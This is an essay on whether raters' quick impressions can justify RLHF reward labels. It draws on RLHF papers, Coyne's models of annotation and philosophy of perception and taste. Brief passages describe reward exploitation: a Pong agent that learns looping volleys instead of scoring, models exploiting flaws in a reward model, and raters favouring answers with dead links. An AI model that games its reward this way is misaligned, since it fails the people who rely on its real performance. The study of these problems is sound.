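# Can a rater's immediate judgement that an output is good justify a reward label?

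## How raters' verdicts become rewards, and what makes a verdict immediate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of their outputs. Developers use it mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because it is very hard to define in code the qualities they want from an answer, such as helpfulness or a tactful tone. A rater, someone the developer pays or asks to judge outputs, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer records each pick as a label, trains a second model on thousands of these labels to score answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

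Raters give no reason for many of their picks, and sometimes they have none to give because one answer simply strikes them as better. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such an impression is a good reason to believe anything. The disagreement matters in practice for RLHF, because developers turn these impressions into rewards that the model learns to pursue.

### From a choice to a reward

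In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, such as points in a video game, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) hid the points from the program and trained it on human choices. Contractors watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and selected the one "in which better things happen". The method also worked for tasks that had no points. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 choices of their own, made in less than an hour.

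Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their procedure was as follows.

1. The developer collects prompts, the requests that a model has to answer. Most of theirs came from customers trying out earlier models, and raters wrote others.
2. A language model, which has already trained on example answers by humans, writes several answers to each prompt. Two are enough. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons in one sitting.
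3. A rater chooses between the answers or ranks them. About 40 contractors, whom the team picked with a screening test, did this work.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the choices. This model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to score above the ones they passed over.
5. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm moves the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits how much it can exploit flaws in the scoring.

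Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process. Some use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Raters take no part in the fifth step, because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people could supply. Christiano and colleagues, for example, gathered human feedback on less than 1% of their programs' interactions with the games and simulations. A reward model replaces the raters, so the language model trains on a prediction of what some rater would have picked. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested correctly predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70% of the time.

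### What the formula takes in

The rule connecting choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r_A for the score of answer A and r_B for the score of answer B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43 and the probability is 1/1.43, or about 70%, so the model predicts that raters will choose A in about 70 of every 100 comparisons between these answers. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 10.85 and 10.

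Training reverses this calculation by starting from the recorded choices and looking for the scores that make them most probable. The reward model's penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.36 if the rater picks A and 1.2 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If raters pick A 70 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85, as before.

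The formula uses only the rater's choice, not their reasons or how sure they were. A 70–30 split might come from 70 people who are certain that A is better and 30 who are equally certain of B, or from 100 people who can barely tell the answers apart and lean slightly towards A. The reward model ends up with the same reward gap between A and B either way. It also gives a choice made on a hunch the same weight as one made after half an hour of checking.

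Developers sometimes collect more than this. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. The team then reduced these marks to a binary choice before training the reward model. Datasets open to outside analysis contain even less. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they typically include the prompt, the candidate answers and the choice, but omit details such as the rater's workload, breaks and time on the task. Leaving out time on the task may matter, because response time can carry information, missing from the label, about how close a choice was, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) found with a perceptual task.

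Christiano and colleagues did allow for some doubt. Their raters could declare a tie, which counted half for each clip, or answer "can't tell", in which case the pair was dropped from the data. The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, the 70% in the example falls to 68%, and no prediction can exceed 95%, however large the gap. The correction applies to the labels as a whole and doesn't help identify which ones are mistakes.

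### Raters at work

How long a verdict takes depends heavily on what the rater has to read or watch. In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds and the contractors answered in three to five seconds on average. Raters still judge short items quickly. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per item when they compared paintings and 27.3 seconds when they scored each painting.

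Text takes longer to judge. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, 100 items of each, and the average judgement took just under a minute, excluding idle pauses. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, gave raters a source document, a deliberately hard question about it and two long responses, and choosing between the responses took 419 seconds, about seven minutes. Speed also varies considerably between raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions, and the median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest annotator to 418 for the slowest. To read every word in 108 seconds, an annotator would have to read more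 than 550 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings.

All these figures combine reading time with judging time. Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters needed some time just to work out what was happening in very short clips, and that beyond a certain length, the time per label grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. A label that took seven minutes may therefore include nearly seven minutes of reading and an immediate verdict, or it may equally include a long deliberation, and the total time alone can't distinguish the two.

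Language models now produce many preference labels, and do so more cheaply than people. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost at one to two cents for a synthetic example and about $1.30 for a human one. At every budget where they trained on both, up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well. Human data overtook it only on helpfulness, at $13,000, for two of the three model families they trained. They measured performance by a language model's verdicts, which they checked against human choices on just 50 comparisons per task, so some of the synthetic data's advantage could come from the judging model having similar preferences to the model that produced the data.

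Raters still help train leading models. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.6. Companies can also gather choices from ordinary customers by showing two answers side by side or putting a thumbs-up button under one, though some use these choices only to compare models. The balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is not public. In mathematics, or wherever a program can check the answer, developers can often do without raters' opinions. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, describes preferences as what developers fall back on when there is no right answer to check against. Raters are also most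 likely to rely on an impression in those cases.

### Quick, uninferred, unexplained

The phrase "snap judgement" conflates three properties of a verdict: it came fast, the rater did not infer it from other beliefs, and it came without reasons. These properties often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

A programmer with twenty years' experience might glance at a function that a model has written and see at once that it will fail. She doesn't infer this from premises. The code looks wrong to her, the way a familiar face can look ill, because of cues she has learned from thousands of earlier bugs. She can usually give a reason for her verdict too, by finding the faulty line within a few seconds if someone asks.

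Suppose a rater compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's lecture. He rereads both and after ten minutes prefers the second, but the only reason he can give is that it is better. Although he took his time, his verdict rests on a bare impression just as much as if he had clicked straight away.

The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors include an example of the opposite case. For one simulated robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and if the two clips were about level on that, the clip with the higher centre won. A contractor who sees the left-hand robot move right while the other stands still can apply the rule and press a key within three seconds. The contractor infers the verdict from a rule and an observation and could state the inference in one sentence, but the label that reaches the reward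 model does not include it.

When the data include no reason for a verdict, this is therefore because of the form the rater filled in. The rater may have had an excellent reason but nowhere on the form to record it.

From here on, an immediate judgement means a verdict that the rater does not consciously infer from other beliefs. The programmer's and the poetry reader's verdicts are immediate, and the contractor's is not. The word "consciously" matters because a great deal goes on in a reader's head before one answer seems better than another. CH-Wang and colleagues describe raters who make a plain choice between long answers as having to "implicitly reason" about their preferences. A judgement can therefore be immediate from the rater's own point of view and still depend on years of practice, or on a weakness for confident prose. Practice makes the programmer's quick verdict worth having,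 while a weakness for confident prose would make a quick verdict suspect, and the rater may be unable to tell which is influencing the judgement.

Most real labels probably mix inference with immediate judgement. A rater infers from something she knows that answer A gets a date wrong, and she also finds A friendlier and easier to follow. CH-Wang and colleagues remark that one response is rarely better than the other in every respect, so she has to set the wrong date against the friendlier tone. Unless the instructions specify how to weigh errors against friendliness, she does this by feel. So even a careful rater with several good reasons may make an immediate judgement when she combines them into an overall verdict.

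How often this happens depends partly on what the developer asks for. The robot contractors had a rule for nearly everything. For an early paper quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

### Whose justification?

The remaining vocabulary comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and reasonable belief. If a woman sniffs some milk and it smells off, most people would agree that it is now reasonable for her to believe the milk has gone bad, even though she has not tested anything or reasoned her way to a conclusion. This is what it means for her to have a justification for the belief. The justification is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something counts against it.

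Then she notices an open packet of blue cheese on the same shelf. The cheese is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens her justification. It gives her a reason to doubt that the smell came from the milk, but doesn't show that the milk is fresh, so she should suspend judgement until she has moved the cheese and sniffed again. A different sort of defeater would be direct evidence that the milk is fresh, such as a receipt showing that her flatmate bought it an hour ago.

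Verdicts are consistent if they repeat, as when she sniffs the milk again after lunch and reaches the same view, or her flatmate sniffs it and agrees. They are accurate if they are right about whether the milk has turned. With the cheese still on the shelf, she and her flatmate could agree all week and be wrong every time. Writers on rating often use "reliability" for both properties, which makes it easy to present evidence of consistency as evidence of accuracy.

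Suppose finally that she leaves a note on the carton reading "off" and goes to work. Her flatmate, who has not smelled anything, comes home and finds the note. If it is reasonable for him to pour the milk away, that is because he knows she has a decent nose, doesn't play jokes, and would have thought of the cheese. Her own justification came from the smell, which he doesn't get from the note.

Whether an immediate judgement can justify a reward label depends on two questions. The first is whether the rater is justified in believing that one output is better than the other. The second is whether the developer, who sees only the rater's choice, is justified in treating it as a sign of quality and building a reward on it.

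A rater may be justified in relying on a verdict when the developer is not, and vice versa. She may have every right to trust her own impression, while the developer, who knows nothing about her and has no record of her past verdicts, has little right to rely on it. Another rater may feel that he is guessing and believe that his picks are worthless, while the developer's records show that they match expert opinion nine times out of ten. The developer then has grounds for using a verdict that the rater himself would not trust.

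The developer also has a burden that the flatmate does not, because a model will train against whatever the labels reward. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human misjudgement played no part, because the labels came from a program that compared the clips by their true reward. The problem was the timing of the labels, since a reward model fitted to early clips captured only part of what counted as playing well as the program's play changed.

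## The view that a label needs no justification

Asking whether a verdict is justified assumes that it reports something, as "It's raining" does, and could be mistaken. According to one view of RLHF, a rater who picks answer A over answer B is doing something closer to ordering soup in a restaurant. Her pick expresses a wish about what the model should do. There is no further fact about quality for her to get wrong, so asking for her evidence would be a misunderstanding.

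Versions of the view differ over whether the wishes that count are those of the company's designers, the public, or the individual rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes the designers' and the public's versions, along with a rival model in which a label is evidence. Coyne doesn't defend any one of the three models as the right account of every label.

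### Extension, authority and evidence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a politician. One answer tells a mild joke and the other politely declines. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer the joke.

Under what Coyne calls the extension model, the raters stand in for the designers, who have opinions about such jokes but no time to read thousands of answers. A rater should pick the answer she thinks the designers would pick, even if she prefers the other one. If the designers look at the pair and prefer the refusal, 70 raters misjudged the designers' wishes, and the designers have no reason to defer to them.

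Under the authority model, the raters decide. Coyne compares a suitable group of raters to a "mini-legislature". Its verdict gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it persuades them, much as a council's vote to close a road gives a driver a reason to take another route even if he thinks the vote was foolish. On this model, the 30 raters who preferred the refusal were outvoted but made no mistake.

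Under the evidence model, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something, and they would be irrational to ignore it just because their own impression differed. The belief may be about a fact, such as whether the joke repeats a false rumour. It may also be about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find the joke offensive, in which case the 70–30 split is itself the finding.

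The choice between these models affects how a developer should run the rating. The table shows what Coyne thinks each one implies. A gold item is a test item whose correct answer the developer has decided in advance.

| Decision | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing raters | People who judge as the designers do; drop those who diverge too much | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | A random or representative sample of the public |
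| Wording the question | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
| Checking labels | Designers' gold items; agreement among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither gold items nor agreement | Neither gold items nor agreement |
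| Combining labels | A single verdict is usually enough | A single verdict is usually enough | The proportion on each side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Dropping raters who disagree with the rest can make sense if all the raters are trying to match the designers' opinion, because it removes errors. It is self-defeating if the raters represent a public that really does disagree, because it removes some of that public's views. Coyne suspects that confusing these two roles helps to explain why trained models sometimes ignore minority views.

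*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) drew an earlier, partly overlapping distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, and descriptive annotation, which surveys the raters' own beliefs. Prescriptive annotation is close to extension, and a descriptive dataset is evidence about what people think. Unlike the authority model, neither paradigm gives raters any power to decide.

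### Three published pipelines

Coyne applies the models to well-known RLHF papers and treats the work of Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI as a clear case of extension, mainly because they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". The quotation is accurate, but it is one of several answers they gave to the question of whom the model was aligned to. They listed the raters' preferences before it and those of OpenAI's customers after it, and they said they took no view on which of these groups was the right source.

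Their procedure still mostly fits the extension model. They favoured applicants whose rankings matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under the extension model, this change in what the researchers wanted is enough to change which label is correct, even though what made an answer true or harmful stayed the same.

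Coyne also finds features in this pipeline that work against extension, a fault Coyne calls self-defeat. One alleged example, a test of how well applicants flagged sensitive text, is weak because the researchers used their own flags as the answer key. A better example is that the researchers asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The question makes sense only if raters know things the researchers don't.

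Another fault is fragmentation, where vague instructions leave each rater to guess what the job is. Coyne cites the instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and argues that a rater can't tell from it whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own sense of the words. The researchers defined all three terms at length. But for borderline cases they told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which replaces the designers' standard with the rater's own. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made the task clear. This is weak evidence against fragmentation, because each rater could have had a different task in mind.

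For the evidence model, Coyne cites Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic paper whose crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne quotes accurately here too, but the same sentence in the paper gives the researchers' reason, which was to test a training technique and not to define the words. They didn't claim that the crowdworkers knew better. The way the researchers picked workers gives Coyne firmer support. They looked at the quality of people's writing, on the conjecture that people who wrote well would also judge well, and they hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

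Other parts of the paper fit other models. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had let crowdworkers' common sense "define" helpful and harmless behaviour, which makes the workers sound more like the people in charge than like witnesses. But they also gave workers examples with verdicts attached, which fits the model of extension, where workers apply given verdicts to similar cases. In one example, an assistant invented the price of a flight, and the researchers called this a terrible response that workers should never reward.

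The third case is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters a rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", asked them to lure Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. Coyne reads this as evidence, because whether a reply breaks a rule looks like an objective matter. It does look objective once the rule is in place, but the researchers wrote the 23 rules themselves, drawing on published work about harms and on advice from a company lawyer. They decided that Sparrow shouldn't offer financial advice, and a chatbot that does so has not made a factual error.

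A single label can therefore depend on a decision about what the standard is and on evidence that the output meets it. Glaese and colleagues hoped that users and affected groups would eventually help write the rules. If that happened, the public would have authority over the standard, but a rater could still be wrong about whether a reply met it.

Coyne rules out combining authority with extension, because raters picked for agreeing with the designers have lost the independence that would give their decisions weight. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different targets, unless the designer simply wants raters to track the facts or the community's opinion. Coyne does allow authority and evidence to go together, as they do in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries tend to get things right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

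A company can also misdescribe its pipeline, for example by presenting raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while screening them for agreement with its staff. Coyne worries that responsibility for harmful outputs would then seem to pass to the raters, even though the company kept control.

### "Better" as "preferred by this person"

A simpler, subjectivist version of the view leaves out both the designers and the public. On this version, a rater who says that A is better means only that she prefers A, and she can hardly be wrong about that. This is close to the assumption economists call revealed preference, that people's choices show what they prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find the same assumption in RLHF and think it fails in general.

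Subjectivism works best for taste. The rater who spent ten minutes on two poems about a goldfish doesn't have to justify preferring the second, and a user doesn't have to justify wanting his own assistant to be brisk rather than chatty. The difficulty comes when a developer uses that user's choice to train a model for other people. His preference is no reason to give a stranger brisk replies unless it is evidence of hers, he has some right to choose for her, or the designers want brisk replies anyway. These are the evidence, authority and extension models again. Subjectivism can explain why his label needs no justification, but not why it should count towards anyone else's reward.

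In the mathematics of reward modelling, a choice doesn't settle what someone prefers, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a standard model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with how much the person values it. For two answers, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the gap is now between the values the rater places on the answers and is multiplied by a number β.

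The number β measures how closely choices follow preferences. At zero the rater picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the answer she values more. A 70% share for A fits a gap of 0.85 with β at 1, but it also fits a gap of 1.7 with β at 0.5. It fits a gap of 0.85 in B's favour with β at −1 too, which would describe a rater who prefers B but tends to choose against her preference.

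The choices alone can't exclude that last possibility, though nobody takes it seriously. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, add that favouring simpler explanations can't exclude it either. Developers rule it out because of what they already believe about people. So even a developer who cares only about preferences uses each label as evidence and has to assume something about how good that evidence is.

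Subjectivism has more trouble with false answers that raters like. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response, but the workers still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A subjectivist could insist that such an answer was better for the worker who liked it. That is hard to believe if the worker wanted to follow the link, and it changes the question, since the researchers had asked about honesty as well as appeal.

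The more attractive reply is that the worker would have chosen differently if she had clicked on the link, and that her informed preference is what matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour informed preferences where developers can obtain them. But then the worker's actual label is only evidence of what she would have chosen with more information, and one can ask how good that evidence is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that RLHF labels are seldom bare preferences. A developer typically asks how well a response follows the instructions, or how well a robot achieves its goal, and the rater has to judge whether something is good of its kind. A rater who dislikes limericks may still recognise a good one, and if she marks it down because she is bored, she hasn't answered the developer's question.

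When a rater reverses her verdict a week later, a subjectivist can say that her taste changed and that both labels were correct when she gave them. Sometimes that will be true, but she may also have had no preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. It distinguishes a person with a real but weak preference, who might choose A in three contexts out of four, from a person who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. It gives the example of a rater who scores a routine greeting very differently on different occasions. Experiments are needed to show how often raters reverse themselves. But since a click may not express a preference at all, even a subjectivist needs somebody to find out whether it does.

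### What extension and authority still have to show

Extension appears to avoid the question of quality by taking the designers' wishes as the standard, but this makes each label a prediction about what the designers want. A developer who relies on the label needs some reason to think that this rater predicts them well, which is why Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants before hiring them. A rater's immediate judgement can justify a label only if her sense of what is good has come to match the designers', through training or by luck. Until somebody has checked that it does, her impression that one answer is better is no evidence of what the designers want.

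The designers' own verdicts can change, too. Glaese and colleagues reproduce an edited chat in which several of them discuss Sparrow's reply to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One researcher objects that the reply assumes the user is female. Another points out that it doesn't, and the first agrees and decides that the conversation is pretty good. Then somebody else notices a different flaw. They were applying their own standards to their own system, and a first impression was still wrong. Raters who reproduced the designers' first impressions would have copied the mistake, so they need to match the verdict that the designers would reach after talking it over.

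Extension is attractive for reasons that don't depend on accuracy. Coyne argues that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, and that the model keeps responsibility for harm with the developer. But it lets a small group of designers decide for everyone who uses the product, which is hard to defend on matters that affect the public.

Appealing to a rater's authority avoids the question of accuracy more completely, but in Coyne's account a lone rater has no authority just by being a rater. A group can acquire authority if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents, at least implicitly, to be bound by its verdicts.

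Few paid raters meet either condition. Ouyang and colleagues described their contractors as clearly unrepresentative of the people their models would affect. In the work by Bai and colleagues, about 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data at one stage because they did the most work, and nobody had chosen them to represent anyone. Even jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne counts as a clear case of authority, lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions. This makes the jury less independent of the developer it is supposed to bind.

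Coyne answers three objections to the model. The first is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking through comparisons. Coyne replies that it means only the ability to give others a somewhat binding reason without relying on expertise. The second is that a rater who is asked what is harmful can only offer an opinion about harm. Coyne replies that many questions are so open and hard that answering them amounts to deciding. The third is that raters answer to the designers who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that can rule against them.

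This last reply shows only that raters could have authority. An agency is independent because the government can't easily dismiss its members for disagreeing and must accept their decisions. A developer could make the same commitment to a panel of raters, but none of the three pipelines above included such a commitment.

### A different model for each part of the task

Coyne mainly recommends that developers split a rating task into dimensions and use the model that suits each, rather than look for one model that fits every label. The company can largely decide whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, so extension is appropriate there, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. Whether reproducing a song's swear words is offensive depends on community standards, so the labels should be evidence about those standards. Whether the assistant gives the right dose of a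 medicine is a matter of fact. Coyne treats whether it should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer as a matter for authority. The election question has a factual answer, but whether a chatbot should refuse to give it is a decision about public life.

The work on Sparrow shows that such splitting can be practical. Glaese and colleagues trained one model to predict rule violations and others to predict which reply raters preferred, and they note that separate rules let developers change each rule's weight afterwards. But splitting costs more, and they doubted that a rater could keep more than a handful of rules in mind at a time.

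Splitting the reward into separate dimensions doesn't remove the need to trade one off against another, such as accuracy against friendliness. Coyne replies that every pipeline with a single reward already makes this trade, usually implicitly, and that developers can also ask whether designers, evidence or a representative body should set the weights. This fairly answers the objection that splitting creates the problem, but it leaves open who should choose among these ways of setting the weights.

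Few labels need no justification. A person rating answers for her own assistant can simply choose on matters of taste. So can a representative panel whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow, provided it is deciding what the model should do and not what is true. Labels on house style, by contrast, must be evidence of what the designers want, and labels on offensiveness must be evidence of what a community thinks. When a rater judges whether a fact is right, whether code will run or whether medical advice is safe, her label must be evidence about the answer itself, and neither her preference nor the designers' can make the label correct.

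## The view that an impression of quality is itself a reason to believe

When a rater judges whether code will run or a date is right, her label has to be evidence about the answer, but often her only basis for it is that the answer struck her as right. Some philosophers think that if an answer strikes a rater as better, she already has a reason to believe it is better, even if she hasn't established that she can trust her impressions.

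### Taking things to be as they seem

The best-known version of the view is phenomenal conservatism, which the American philosopher Michael Huemer has defended since 2001. The name refers to keeping to appearances until something counts against them. According to Huemer's *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it in the absence of defeaters.

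A seeming is a conscious state in which something strikes a person as true or good. Seemings come from the senses, memory, awareness of one's own mind and thought, as when it seems obvious that nothing can be entirely blue and entirely red at once. Huemer treats them all alike. He accepts that they are often wrong and claims only that it is reasonable to believe them by default.

On this view, the impression itself justifies the belief. A man who seems to remember having soup for lunch has a reason to believe he did, without first reasoning that his memory is usually good. But the justification may be slight. Huemer added the words "at least some degree" to his statement of the view in 2007, because a weak and wavering impression shouldn't license full belief. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, he adds that a belief with serious practical consequences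 may need more justification before anyone acts on it. A rater could therefore have some reason to believe that answer A is better even if nobody has enough reason to train a model on her verdict.

The encyclopedia entry also names the two sorts of defeater in the earlier milk example. The receipt was a rebutting defeater and the blue cheese an undercutting one. A rater who finds a wrong date in answer A has a rebutting defeater for her impression that A is accurate. If she learns that she tends to favour whichever answer she reads first, she has an undercutting one.

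Laurence BonJour, a critic of Huemer's, holds that an intuition justifies a belief only after reasonably careful thought. Huemer replies that even a cursory glance gives some justification, but that people know carelessness leads to mistakes, and this knowledge usually defeats that justification. If people found that they made more mistakes when they thought for too long, he suggests, they might just as sensibly require quick judgements. On this view, a rater's three-second verdict is suspect only to the extent that there is evidence that quick verdicts of that kind go wrong.

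### Why reasons have to stop somewhere

A rater who prefers answer A may say that it is easier to follow and, if asked why, that it explains its terms before using them. If the questions continue, she will eventually have to say that it just reads that way to her. Huemer's *Evidence Is Seemings*, based on his contribution to a 2024 debate, traces a detective's reasoning back in the same way. The detective thinks a suspect is guilty because the suspect's DNA was at the scene, and that belief ultimately rests on what an investigator saw, a hair, and on what other people saw, the testing equipment.

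If every belief needed support from another belief, the chain would never end. Phenomenal conservatives end it at seemings, which can support a belief without needing support themselves. Moretti observes in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* that it would be odd to blame somebody for how things seem to her.

This regress argument shows that people must accept some things without a further reason, unless reasons can run in a circle or go on forever. It doesn't show that an overall impression of quality is a good place to stop. Someone who distrusts such impressions could ask the rater to keep giving reasons until she reaches something more basic, such as what she sees on the page or remembers about the subject.

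BonJour thinks a person also needs a reason to believe that her seemings tend to be true. Huemer replies in the encyclopedia that this demand starts a second regress, because one could then ask for a reason to trust that reason. His reply works against anyone who makes the demand of every belief. It is much weaker against a developer who asks whether one rater's impressions of legal answers are usually right, because the developer can rely on ordinary sight and memory while checking.

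Huemer's other main argument is that rejecting his principle is self-defeating. It goes as follows.

1. People base almost all their beliefs on how things seem to them. The exceptions, such as wishful thinking and leaps of faith, are not serious candidates for justified belief.
2. A belief is justified only if the thing it is actually based on provides justification. Huemer's example is Henry, who knows excellent arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept it until his tarot reader tells him it is true. Henry has good reasons available, but his belief rests on the tarot reading and so is unjustified.
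3. If seemings provide no justification, it follows that almost no belief is justified.
4. The belief that seemings provide no justification is itself one of these, because whoever holds it does so because it, or an argument for it, seems right.

Huemer grants that this argument shows only that nobody could be justified in rejecting his principle. To prove the principle itself, he also assumes that at least one belief is justified.

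Other philosophers dispute the argument, and Hasan, in *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification*, concludes that it fails. The objection that matters most for raters is that a critic need only admit that some seemings justify beliefs. Huemer replies that the critic must then find a relevant difference between seemings that justify and those that don't, and that, because of step 2, this difference must also affect what people believe. Peter Markie, another critic, has a good answer. Some conditions may enable a seeming to justify a belief even though they aren't part of the belief's basis. An experienced nurse can believe that a baby is ill because it looks ill to her, without thinking about her twenty years on the ward. But the look may justify her belief only because of those years. A rater's impression could likewise justify her judgement only because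 she is competent, and the self-defeat argument doesn't rule this out.

Moretti quotes a simpler argument from Matthew McGrath, based on what else a person could reasonably do. If A seems better and the rater has no evidence against it, it would be strange to believe that B is better, and she has no particular reason to suspend judgement, so the remaining option is to believe that A is better. The argument is even harder to resist when the form offers only A or B, since picking the answer that seems worse would be perverse. But then it shows only that she chose sensibly, and if she had almost no evidence, her choice is still poor evidence for anyone else.

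### Taste and conscience

Philosophers defended immediate verdicts about quality long before phenomenal conservatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes a group of early eighteenth-century French literary theorists, *les géomètres*, who wanted criticism to be as rigorous as mathematics. Their opponents defended what the entry calls the immediacy thesis, that people sense beauty, much as they sense a flavour, rather than inferring it. Jean-Baptiste Dubos wrote in 1719 that people judge a ragout by tasting it, without needing to know the rules of cookery or work out the proportions of its ingredients. Immanuel Kant held a similar view in 1790. If a poem failed to please him and its author cited the rules of famous critics to prove it beautiful, he would stop his ears and sooner believe that the rules were false.

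David Hume separated understanding a work from judging it. A reader may need reasoning, comparison and knowledge to understand a poem properly, but her response to it can then be immediate. This was his reply to the objection that poems are more complicated than stews and take thought to understand. If he was right, a label that takes a rater seven minutes can still record an immediate verdict.

A rater's impression of an output depends partly on what kind of thing she takes it to be. The entry describes an argument by Kendall Walton about Picasso's *Guernica*, which looks violent and dynamic when seen as a painting. Walton imagines a kind of artwork, called a guernica, that has the same colours and shapes but a surface moulded like a relief map. Picasso's flat canvas might look cold and lifeless to someone who saw it as a guernica. Similarly, a terse answer written for a programmer can strike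 a rater as rude if she takes it for ordinary conversation. Her impression would be immediate and vivid, but it would rest on a mistake about what kind of answer she was reading.

Hume thought some people's immediate responses were better than others'. In his 1757 essay on the standard of taste, he said that good critics have sound sense and delicate perception, have practised and made comparisons, and have cleared their minds of prejudice. The standard was their joint verdict. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same cask. One praises it apart from a hint of leather, and the other apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key confirms both verdicts, though neither man could have argued for his.

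The theories of taste make a strong case that a sound verdict on quality need not come from stated reasons, but they give less help in telling a sound verdict from a mere liking. Kant distinguished judging something beautiful, which demands everyone's agreement, from finding it agreeable, which is private enjoyment, and he held that both are immediate. A rater's pleasure in a breezy tone is as immediate as her recognition that an answer is well written, so she can't use immediacy to tell them apart.

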